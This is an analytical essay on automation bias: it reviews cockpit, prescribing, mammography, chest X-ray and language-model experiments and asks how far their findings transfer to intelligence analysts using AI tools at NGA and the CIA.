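# Transferring medical and aviation automation-bias findings to intelligence analysis

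## Automation bias and the work of intelligence analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists have studied it mostly in pilots and clinicians, and found it in both. They have run far fewer experiments on intelligence analysts, who turn satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports and public sources into assessments for governments and armed forces. Like radiologists, analysts now use software that marks objects in images. They also use text generators that did not exist when most of the experiments were done. Whether the older findings hold for analysts depends a good deal on what they are doing and what they are able to check.

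Automation bias means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who accepts a dependable tool's answer on a trivial matter without checking it may be using time well, so agreement with a tool does not prove bias. Identifying bias also requires knowing how often the tool is right and what the analyst would have concluded without it.

### Omission, commission and complacency

A person makes an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a cockpit alerting system gives no alert while the oil pressure in one engine falls. The gauge shows the drop, but the crew are used to hearing an alert and do not look at it. In a clinic, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms leaves a small tumour unmarked, and the radiologist passes the image as normal. An imagery analyst makes the same error when a detector draws no box around a missile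 launcher at the edge of a wood and the analyst moves on to the next frame.

A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it. The following examples are hypothetical. A crew shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, despite a normal temperature reading in front of them. A doctor sees "atrial fibrillation" on an electrocardiograph's printout and starts treatment, though the tracing shows a regular rhythm. An analyst reports a launcher because the software labelled it one, though last week's picture shows the same vehicle refuelling aircraft. The requirement that contrary evidence be available matters more for the analyst than for the crew or the doctor, because analysts often have no evidence that could expose a wrong label. Accepting the label in that case is a mistake but not a commission error.

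Complacency is the habit of checking a machine less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. An analyst who never opens the original behind a machine translation is complacent even if months pass without a bad translation. To detect complacency, researchers have to record what analysts open and look at, because the analysts' final answers may all be correct.

Asking people how much they rely on a machine does not work well. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) ran experiments on people working with AI advice. Hood came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, and did the work during a research fellowship at National Intelligence University. Participants who received more explainable recommendations reported relying on them more, but did not. People who rated themselves non-experts accepted the advice significantly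 more often when its presentation changed each time, while self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People may therefore also rely too little on AI advice, which a study that looks only for automation bias can miss.

### Counting the errors

Take an analyst who looks at 1,000 satellite images, 20 of which contain a missile launcher. The numbers are invented.

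| | Analyst answers "launcher" | Analyst answers "no launcher" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher present | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No launcher present | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the analyst calls targets, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the analyst calls targets, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Neither number means much alone, since an analyst who answers "launcher" every time has a perfect hit rate.

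Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates. It supposes that each image leaves the analyst with an impression of some strength. Impressions from images with launchers form one bell curve, and impressions from images without them form another of the same width, further down the scale. The sensitivity index, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, so it measures how well the observer tells targets from non-targets. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the observer answers "launcher", so it measures how much evidence the observer requires. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

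d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ [0.84 − 1.28] = 0.22

A d′ of zero would mean that the analyst could not tell the two sorts of image apart. A positive c means that the analyst leans towards answering "no launcher". A more cautious colleague might find only 12 of the 20 launchers but raise only 30 false alarms. The colleague's d′ would still be about 2.1, but c would be higher, at about 0.8. This means that the colleague can tell the images apart equally well but needs more evidence before reporting a launcher.

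This distinction is useful for automation bias because a machine's flag can change either quantity. It might help the analyst distinguish launchers from other objects, which raises d′, or it might only shift the criterion. In the second case, the analyst accepts weaker evidence where the software has drawn a box (more commission errors) and demands stronger evidence where it has not (more omission errors). Some shift is correct, because a flag from a decent detector makes it more likely that a launcher is present. Automation bias is the part of the shift that the detector's accuracy does not justify.

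Target prevalence and machine error rate are also easy to confuse. Target prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing sought, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The machine error rate is the share of cases in which the machine's output is wrong. If the table described a detector instead of a person, the detector would be wrong in 4 + 98 = 102 cases, an error rate of 10.2%. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, with a hit rate of zero, but it would be wrong in only 20 cases, an error rate of 2%. The error rate also depends on prevalence. If the first detector were moved to a depot where half the images contain launchers, and its hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, its error rate would rise to 15%.

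Prevalence determines how often the analyst sees a target, while the machine's error rate determines how often there is a mistake for the analyst to catch. We may therefore learn little about the effect of one from an experiment that varies only the other.

### Finding objects in imagery

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot watch a foreign missile site or sit in on a foreign cabinet themselves. Software adds a further delegation, from the analyst to the machine, which can cover the senses, the sense-making or some of each.

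Imagery analysis is the clearest case of analysts delegating perception to software. NGA runs the geospatial side of Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as its flagship AI project. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven's computer vision detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. It produces labelled detections and sometimes alerts. Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told a House subcommittee in April that analysts use these detections to triage images quickly, exploit them and pass on the results.

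In The Cipher Brief's interview *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, compared the agency's job with an airport passport gate, where a face fills about 80% of the camera's view. The objects NGA looks for fill about 0.02% of the view, and other countries are trying to hide them. That figure is a share of the picture's area, not target prevalence, which is the share of pictures that contain a target. Whitworth also separated the mission of warning, which means noticing a departure from what a place normally looks like, from targeting, which means telling combatants from non-combatants. The obvious danger is a miss in warning and a false alarm in targeting.

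An analyst can check a detection against the pixels themselves, earlier pictures of the same spot, and other kinds of sensor. Whitworth wanted several overlapping sources behind any positive identification. It is harder for an outsider to establish how well the detector performs by itself. NGA credits Maven with progress towards models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" but gives no hit or false alarm rates, and the 80% improvement in a year that Whitworth quoted was in speed. Hood recommends measuring the person and the machine together as well as the machine alone, so even good figures for the detector would not be enough.

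The results go to military commands, policymakers and other software systems, some without passing through an analyst. Freedberg (2025) reported that NGA now puts a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around such products, so that commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President know that no human worked on them. With no analyst involved, only the reader can over-rely on these products, and the reader will usually have much less to check them against than an analyst would.

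### Sorting and translating text

Interception and open-source collection produce far more words than anyone can read. AI tools give analysts rankings, translations, transcripts or summaries of this material. By 2024 the CIA was using AI for all of these, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). The institute's main example is OSIRIS, a platform shared with other US agencies, which uses a large language model to synthesise open-source material. Analysts can also question OSIRIS through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) reports that the FBI uses AI to help prioritise tips.

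The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and signals, has spoken about this more cautiously. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, described most of it as something for the near future. He said the agency was "looking at" how to triage much more with AI, and that analysts would likely use it to evaluate scattered pieces of information, which now takes days or weeks.

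Analysts can in principle check a machine translation against the original recording or document, but only if they know the language, and checking soon uses up the time the software saved. Ranking errors are harder to catch. A mistranslation is at least on the screen, where an analyst may notice an odd phrase and question it, but the analyst never sees a message that the software ranked 40,000th. The only real check is to sample the discarded messages from time to time, and complacency here would mean failing to do so.

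The translation or summary usually goes to another analyst, who builds it into a longer assessment. Analysts can therefore pass an error on to others before it reaches anyone who knows that a machine was involved.

### Drafting and testing judgments

The newest use comes closest to delegating sense-making. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as promising that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the conclusions at the head of an assessment, and often the only part a busy reader reads, so it is a little hard to see how software could help draft them without doing some of the thinking.

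Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, but Ellis's remarks, as Defense One relays them, support only the claim that the CIA used AI to generate it. The difference matters here because an analyst could have shown automation bias only if they reviewed the draft.

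Software can also check a draft that a person has written, as the CIA plans to do by comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. Such a tool might reduce the errors that analysts make unaided, but it might also cause omission errors if analysts took a lack of comments as approval.

An analyst can check a generated judgment against the underlying reports, if the draft cites them faithfully, and against the intelligence community's written standards. Those standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives, among other things. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the AI directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, leaves analytic bias to the same standards. But a draft can meet every formal requirement and still be wrong about what a foreign government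 intends, and the truth may come out years later or never. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the raw material of any question worth an analyst's time as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. The finished product goes to policymakers and military leaders, normally after editors and other reviewers have read it.

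Intelligence analysis covers several different tasks. Finding a launcher in a satellite image resembles radiology, in that a trained observer searches a picture for something small, software marks candidates, and a researcher who knows the right answers can fill in a table like the one above. Judging a government's intentions from a folder of reports is more like diagnosis from a written case, where a physician reads a history of mixed quality, forms hypotheses and is then shown a suggested answer. For this kind of judgment, there is often no agreed list of targets and non-targets to count. Sorting text falls between the two, and its closest clinical equivalent is probably the triage of referral letters. A result from mammography therefore applies fairly directly to the NGA analyst searching images, but only loosely to the CIA analyst judging intentions.

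### The push to adopt

Agencies have practical reasons to hand more of this work to AI. Hood traces their interest in AI to a gap between what policymakers ask for and what the agencies can do, as data and rivals multiplied faster than budgets. The gap is likely to widen, as Bredenkamp expects the volume of data entering the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

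The CIA's leadership has chosen speed, with Ratcliffe (2026) promising in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He also insisted that good intelligence needs good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow. It is still unclear how much people will decide. President Trump's 2026 memo on AI for defence and national security agencies did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The same article describes revised Pentagon principles for selecting battle targets, under which AI could initiate an action while a human monitors. Currently, the human takes the first step. The change would put the human in a monitoring role, where complacency is the concern.

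A warning about automation bias in intelligence analysis has come from inside the US intelligence community. According to this argument, analysts may give generated assessments too much weight because they are fluent and confident, and the same systems can produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts stop interpreting the evidence themselves and instead judge a machine's interpretation of it. Under time pressure or a heavy workload, they may then accept the generated content uncritically. The argument does not include experimental results or a count of how many flawed drafts analysts accept, with or without a deadline. To measure this, a researcher would have to plant known errors in generated drafts, give them to working analysts under different deadlines, and count how many errors remain.

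## What experiments with pilots and clinicians found

Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied automation bias since the early 1990s, usually by planting known errors and counting how many go uncaught. In most of these experiments, people made mistakes because they followed a faulty tool. How often this happens is harder to determine, because the experiments differ in how often the tool erred, what other information participants could see, and what the researchers compared them with.

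### Checklists in a simulated cockpit

In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built two electronic versions of the checklist that airline crews use when they shut down an engine. One required pilots to confirm each item themselves. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items complete automatically. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared both with a paper checklist in a simulation involving an engine shutdown. They concluded that crews gather less information, and may make dangerous errors, when a checklist encourages them to read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of the aircraft's own systems. Asking crews to perform the steps from memory had a similar effect, so automation was not the only reason they gathered less information.

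Later writers often report that 75% of crews with the automated checklist in this simulation shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. These figures deserve little weight because the groups were probably very small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what is probably the same simulation, with twelve crews from one airline and three kinds of checklist. If each crew used only one kind, there were about four crews per checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. If the checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews were going to shut down the wrong engine anyway, chance would still split them at least that unevenly nearly half the time.

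In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays instead of dials, in flight scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors. But the best-controlled figures from this research come from students.

### Students with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work done with Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

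Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, an error rate of 12%. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
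| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The students without the aid hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed about 41% of them. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

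Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, and the table allows a rough estimate of when such an aid stops being worth having. On the events it handled correctly, it raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 it got wrong, accuracy fell from about 99% to 47%, a loss of 51.6 points. If e is the aid's error rate, the gain exceeds the loss as long as

12.7 × (1 − e) > 51.6 × e

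which holds while e is below about 20%. This assumes that people would react to rare errors just as these students reacted to frequent ones, and that may well be false. But it does show that a strong automation bias and a useful tool can go together.

The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was infallible. On average, they believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones (−0.44). Skitka's discussion mistakenly reverses this last relationship. It also mistakenly gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, when 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.

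In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce the errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Neither telling them they must verify every instruction, nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen, nor giving them a co-pilot made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. This seems plausible, since a warning can make people doubt an instruction they see, but omission errors happen when no instruction appears.

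The perfectly accurate gauges are similar to those in a modern cockpit. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that cockpit instruments match the outside world almost perfectly as long as they are consistent with one another. A pilot can therefore catch many errors by looking for disagreements between displays. Her example of a failure is a fatal Airbus crash near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had left the controls in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. Checking the active mode would have exposed the error.

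### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Hospital doctors often prescribe through software that warns them about dangerous drugs and combinations. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, correctly warned against the unsafe drug for another three, and missed the unsafe drug but warned against a safe one for the remaining three.

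The students could check any alert in a standard drug reference, available from the prescribing screen. The researchers told them to check every alert this way and to believe the reference if it disagreed with the alert.

Without alerts, students prescribed the unsafe drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, and incorrect ones raised it to 78% by causing omission errors. Incorrect alerts also caused commission errors. Students withheld the safe drug in 64% of scenarios where the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts.

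Lyell and colleagues also report that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Those percentages compare totals of 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones. The rates per scenario are a better guide, because the totals include slips unrelated to the alerts, many of them transcription errors. The totals also seem to come from unequal numbers of scenarios (324, 338 and 356), because the researchers excluded scenarios in which a planned interruption did not occur.

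The researchers had described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, when they were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. Students who believed the description, and who missed half of the unsafe drugs when working alone, had some reason to trust the software. But they also had clear instructions to check the alerts and an easy way to do so. Some did check, and overrode a false alert because the reference listed no such interaction.

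Opening the reference may not be enough to prevent errors, however. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies in which people followed a wrong recommendation after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers can therefore use a record of what people open to detect complacency, but not to confirm that people who looked took in what they saw.

The experiment also varied the task's difficulty. Simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and three drugs, while complex ones contained 17 pieces of information and eight drugs. In some simple scenarios, the software interrupted students with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed the number of omission or commission errors when the alerts were incorrect. Difficulty may still matter, because the complex scenarios were probably not much harder: students without alerts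 missed the unsafe drug in 46% of simple scenarios and 48% of complex ones. After an interruption, students could also see where they were from the half-finished prescription still on the screen.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the wider field in 2012 and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a risk of 40% would rise to about 50%. On the same measure, incorrect alerts in the prescribing experiment raised the risk of missing an unsafe drug by 58%, and the students with the cockpit aid missed more than 13 times as many unannounced events as those without it. The last ratio is large mainly because the unaided students missed almost nothing. Such ratios depend so much on how well people do without help that they are nearly useless for comparing tasks.

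### Radiologists and a pretend AI

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the grade helps doctors decide what happens to the patient next. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

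| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch told the society that he had expected wrong suggestions to affect less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced. Experience did give some protection, as inexperienced radiologists followed suggested grades that were too high significantly more than either of the other groups did.

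These effects are among the largest in the literature, but they are easy to overinterpret. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study does not show how they would have done alone. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would have graded 60% correctly without help. Correct suggestions would then have added about 20 points, and wrong ones would have subtracted about 40. The 60-point gap in the table is the sum of the two, and only the loss can reflect automation bias. Mammograms are also more ambiguous than gauges. Two competent radiologists may disagree about a grade, and one who is torn between two grades may reasonably choose the one the software suggested.

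### Radiologists and a real AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) included readings made without AI help. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an existing system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which gave a probability for each of several conditions. The researchers planted no errors, so the AI's mistakes were the ones it normally made.

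The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. CheXpert had access only to the X-ray. The history can matter a good deal. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is more likely to be an infection if the patient has had a persistent cough.

The AI model CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Giving them the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not simply ignored them. Confident predictions improved performance, and uncertain ones worsened it. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were confident.

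To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. Their model, slightly simplified, is

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what they have already seen. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, meaning the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own evidence. They call the opposite "automation neglect". The radiologists showed automation neglect. They also wrongly treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

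When the two mistakes combine, a radiologist can underweight the AI's output and still move too far towards it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist looks at a shadow and thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that output were entirely new evidence, the odds would rise to 6 to 4, or 60%. But the AI's output depends on the same shadow. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one to the radiologist, the output is only twice as common in those with pneumonia, so the correct odds are 2 to 4, or 33%. If the radiologist treats the AI as independent but gives it only half weight (b = 0.5, d = 1), the odds are multiplied by √6, or about 2.4, and the estimate becomes 38%, which is still above the correct 33%.

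This helps reconcile the two radiology experiments. People may generally give an AI too little weight but still rely on it too much in particular cases, especially where they mistake its agreement with them for a second opinion. The experiments also differed in ways that would have encouraged more reliance on the pretend AI, which suggested a single grade and got its first ten answers right. CheXpert gave probabilities, and participants saw figures on its accuracy and 50 example cases before they began.

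Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray. In most cases the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely a radiologist with the AI's help. Assisted reading would be the best choice much more often if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, so the result reflects how they used the predictions rather than a fixed limit on what assistance can do.

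### Physicians and language models

All of these experiments used narrow tools that announced, flagged or graded something. Language models also produce explanations and arguments, and the few experiments on them are the closest to the work of an analyst who judges a government's intentions from a folder of reports.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that compared physicians with and without a language model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers, so over-reliance is unlikely to have been their main problem.

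Qazi and colleagues tested how incorrect AI advice affects diagnosis by giving 44 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. The group that received only correct advice scored 84.9%, while the group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. In June 2026, the same researchers reported a trial of 72 physicians in which cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

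Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these trials are weak evidence of how often a current model would mislead a physician. They are better evidence of how physicians respond to misleading advice. But Qazi's first trial, like the mammography experiment, had no group working without AI. Its 11.6-point gap shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done alone.

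Sánchez is similarly cautious about the medical evidence as a whole, rating the benefits of AI in detection tasks as demonstrated but noting that the evidence that relying on AI harms performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. A single author chose the studies for the review, and a different selection might have led to a somewhat different verdict. Still, the distinction seems fair, because researchers have repeatedly shown that wrong advice leads people into error but have much less evidence on the net harm in ordinary practice.

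### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Participants | How often the tool was wrong | What participants could check | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students | 12 of 100 events | Gauges and a map, always correct | Students without the aid |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | A standard drug reference | The same students without alerts |
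| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct suggestions | The mammogram | The same radiologists with correct suggestions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | As often as the real system erred | The X-ray, and sometimes the clinical history | Readings without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | The written case | Physicians with correct advice |

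The researchers in all these experiments had an answer key. They programmed the gauges and chose drugs that were unambiguously safe or unsafe. The key was less certain for the chest X-rays, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case, and counted a condition as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. A radiologist who correctly disagreed with the specialists would have been marked down. Even so, the researchers had a fixed answer for each case when they needed it.

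The planted errors were also far more frequent than the errors of a good tool in routine use. In the last 40 mammograms of the pretend-AI experiment, the suggestions were wrong at a rate of 300 in 1,000. Sánchez reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. With AI support, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm, and 1.55 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that came to light between screening rounds. Screening with AI support was therefore wrong for roughly 17 women in 1,000. That rate reflects the combined work of the radiologists and the software, and the software's own error rate may have been higher.

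Researchers have a practical reason for planting so many errors. If only one suggestion in 100 had been wrong, each radiologist would have had to grade 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors. But the high error rate gave participants far more chances to discover that the tool was unreliable than most users of a good tool ever get. It also means that we cannot use their overall scores to judge whether a good tool helps more than it harms.

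Finally, the researchers in these experiments planted wrong outputs but left the evidence against them intact. When the cockpit aid gave a wrong instruction, the gauge beside it was still correct, and when the prescribing software missed an unsafe drug, the drug reference still listed the danger. An opponent who wanted the error to go unnoticed would have tampered with the gauge and the drug reference too.

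## What must hold for a finding to carry over

The claim that a finding about radiologists also holds for intelligence analysts may mean that the same mechanism operates in both groups, that the effect has the same direction, or that it has the same size. Each of these needs different evidence, but it is easy to argue for one and then rely on another.

### Mechanism, direction and size

One possible mechanism for automation bias is that software steers attention, so that people look where it has drawn a box and search less elsewhere. Similar error rates among radiologists and analysts would not show that this happens in both groups, because similar errors can have different causes. A researcher would have to observe the process in both, for instance by recording eye movements.

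A team at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found that radiologists reading mammograms with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that the radiologists also detected cancer more accurately with AI.

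In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. On those 14, the median hit rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With the tool, the readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 compared with 0.47).

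Steered attention could contribute to both results, since it helps when the box is on the cancer and harms when the cancer is somewhere else. Evidence that a mechanism operates in a new setting therefore does not show whether its effect there will be good or bad. Attention is also probably not the whole explanation. The readers' hits fell by nearly half although they searched only about 6% less, so they probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

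One possible claim about direction is that analysts are more likely to err with a wrong output than with no output. Testing this requires a comparison with unaided work, which several of the medical experiments lack. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, recommend varying the people, treatment, outcome measure and context, then testing whether the effect keeps its sign. They stress that generalising an effect's direction requires much weaker assumptions than generalising its size.

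But even the direction of an effect can depend on details. The British readers did better with the tool when it wrongly flagged healthy tissue, correctly clearing 39% of those cases with it and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the tool gave each flag a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, it displayed three flags with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. The readers may also have become more reluctant to report cancer between the two rounds, which would raise correct clearances and lower hits whatever the tool did. In either case, the claim that wrong advice causes errors has to specify the kind of wrong advice and what appears on the screen before it can transfer to analysts.

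The size of an effect is the hardest thing to carry over, because anything that changes it must be the same in both settings or the researcher must adjust for the difference. That includes how bias is measured. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI support. This rate covers only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment. The radiologists in the pretend-AI mammography experiment showed gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points between correct and wrong suggestions, but we can't tell from these results which group was more biased because the two studies measured different quantities.

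### Adjusting for a different workforce

An effect modifier is a feature of the people, task or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. Experience seems to be one, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones. If a hospital's staff are more experienced than the people in the experiment, wrong suggestions should reduce their accuracy less, and a standard method can estimate how much less.

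Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain it with an imaginary trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the researchers know the effect for each age group in Los Angeles, they can weight each group's result by its share of New York's population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all levels of z

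Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that an experimenter imposed the treatment x, z is the level of the modifier, and the star marks the new setting. The result in the new setting is the average of the results at each level of the modifier, weighted by that level's share in the new setting. The formula assumes that the result at each level is the same in both places, so a 70-year-old in New York has to respond as a 70-year-old in Los Angeles would.

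In a hypothetical hospital, 20% of the radiologists are inexperienced, 30% moderately experienced and 50% very experienced. Each group is as accurate as Dratsch and colleagues found it to be when the pretend AI was wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Share of the hospital's radiologists | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20% | 4.0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 30% | 7.4 points |
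| Very experienced | 45.5% | 50% | 22.8 points |
| Whole hospital | | 100% | About 34% |

The 27 radiologists in the experiment averaged about 27%, so the estimate for the more senior workforce is about seven points higher. Most of that estimate comes from the bottom row of radiologists, a group of five, according to RSNA. Given the group's size and the spread in its scores, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. That uncertainty alone could put the hospital's figure anywhere from just under 30% to 40%.

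The same arithmetic shows why the direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size. In the mammography experiment, readers at all three levels of experience were less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, so any mix of the three groups must also show a drop. The mix can change the direction only if the effect reverses at some level of a modifier, as it may have for the British readers when the wrong output was a false alarm instead of a missed cancer.

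### Why 34% is not an estimate for analysts

Suppose an intelligence agency also has 20% inexperienced, 30% moderately experienced and 50% very experienced imagery analysts. The 34% figure would be meaningless in a briefing about them, even though the calculation would be correct.

The levels describe experience with mammograms. An analyst who has spent 15 years looking at missile sites has none, and there is no reason to expect those years to protect against automation bias as well as 15 years of reading mammograms would. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency mattered only because it was correlated with age. New Yorkers with a given proficiency might be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same proficiency, and would then respond differently to the treatment.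 Years of service may likewise be a proxy for whatever protects a radiologist, perhaps the number of confirmed cancers seen. An analyst with the same years of service may have had much less of whatever provides that protection.

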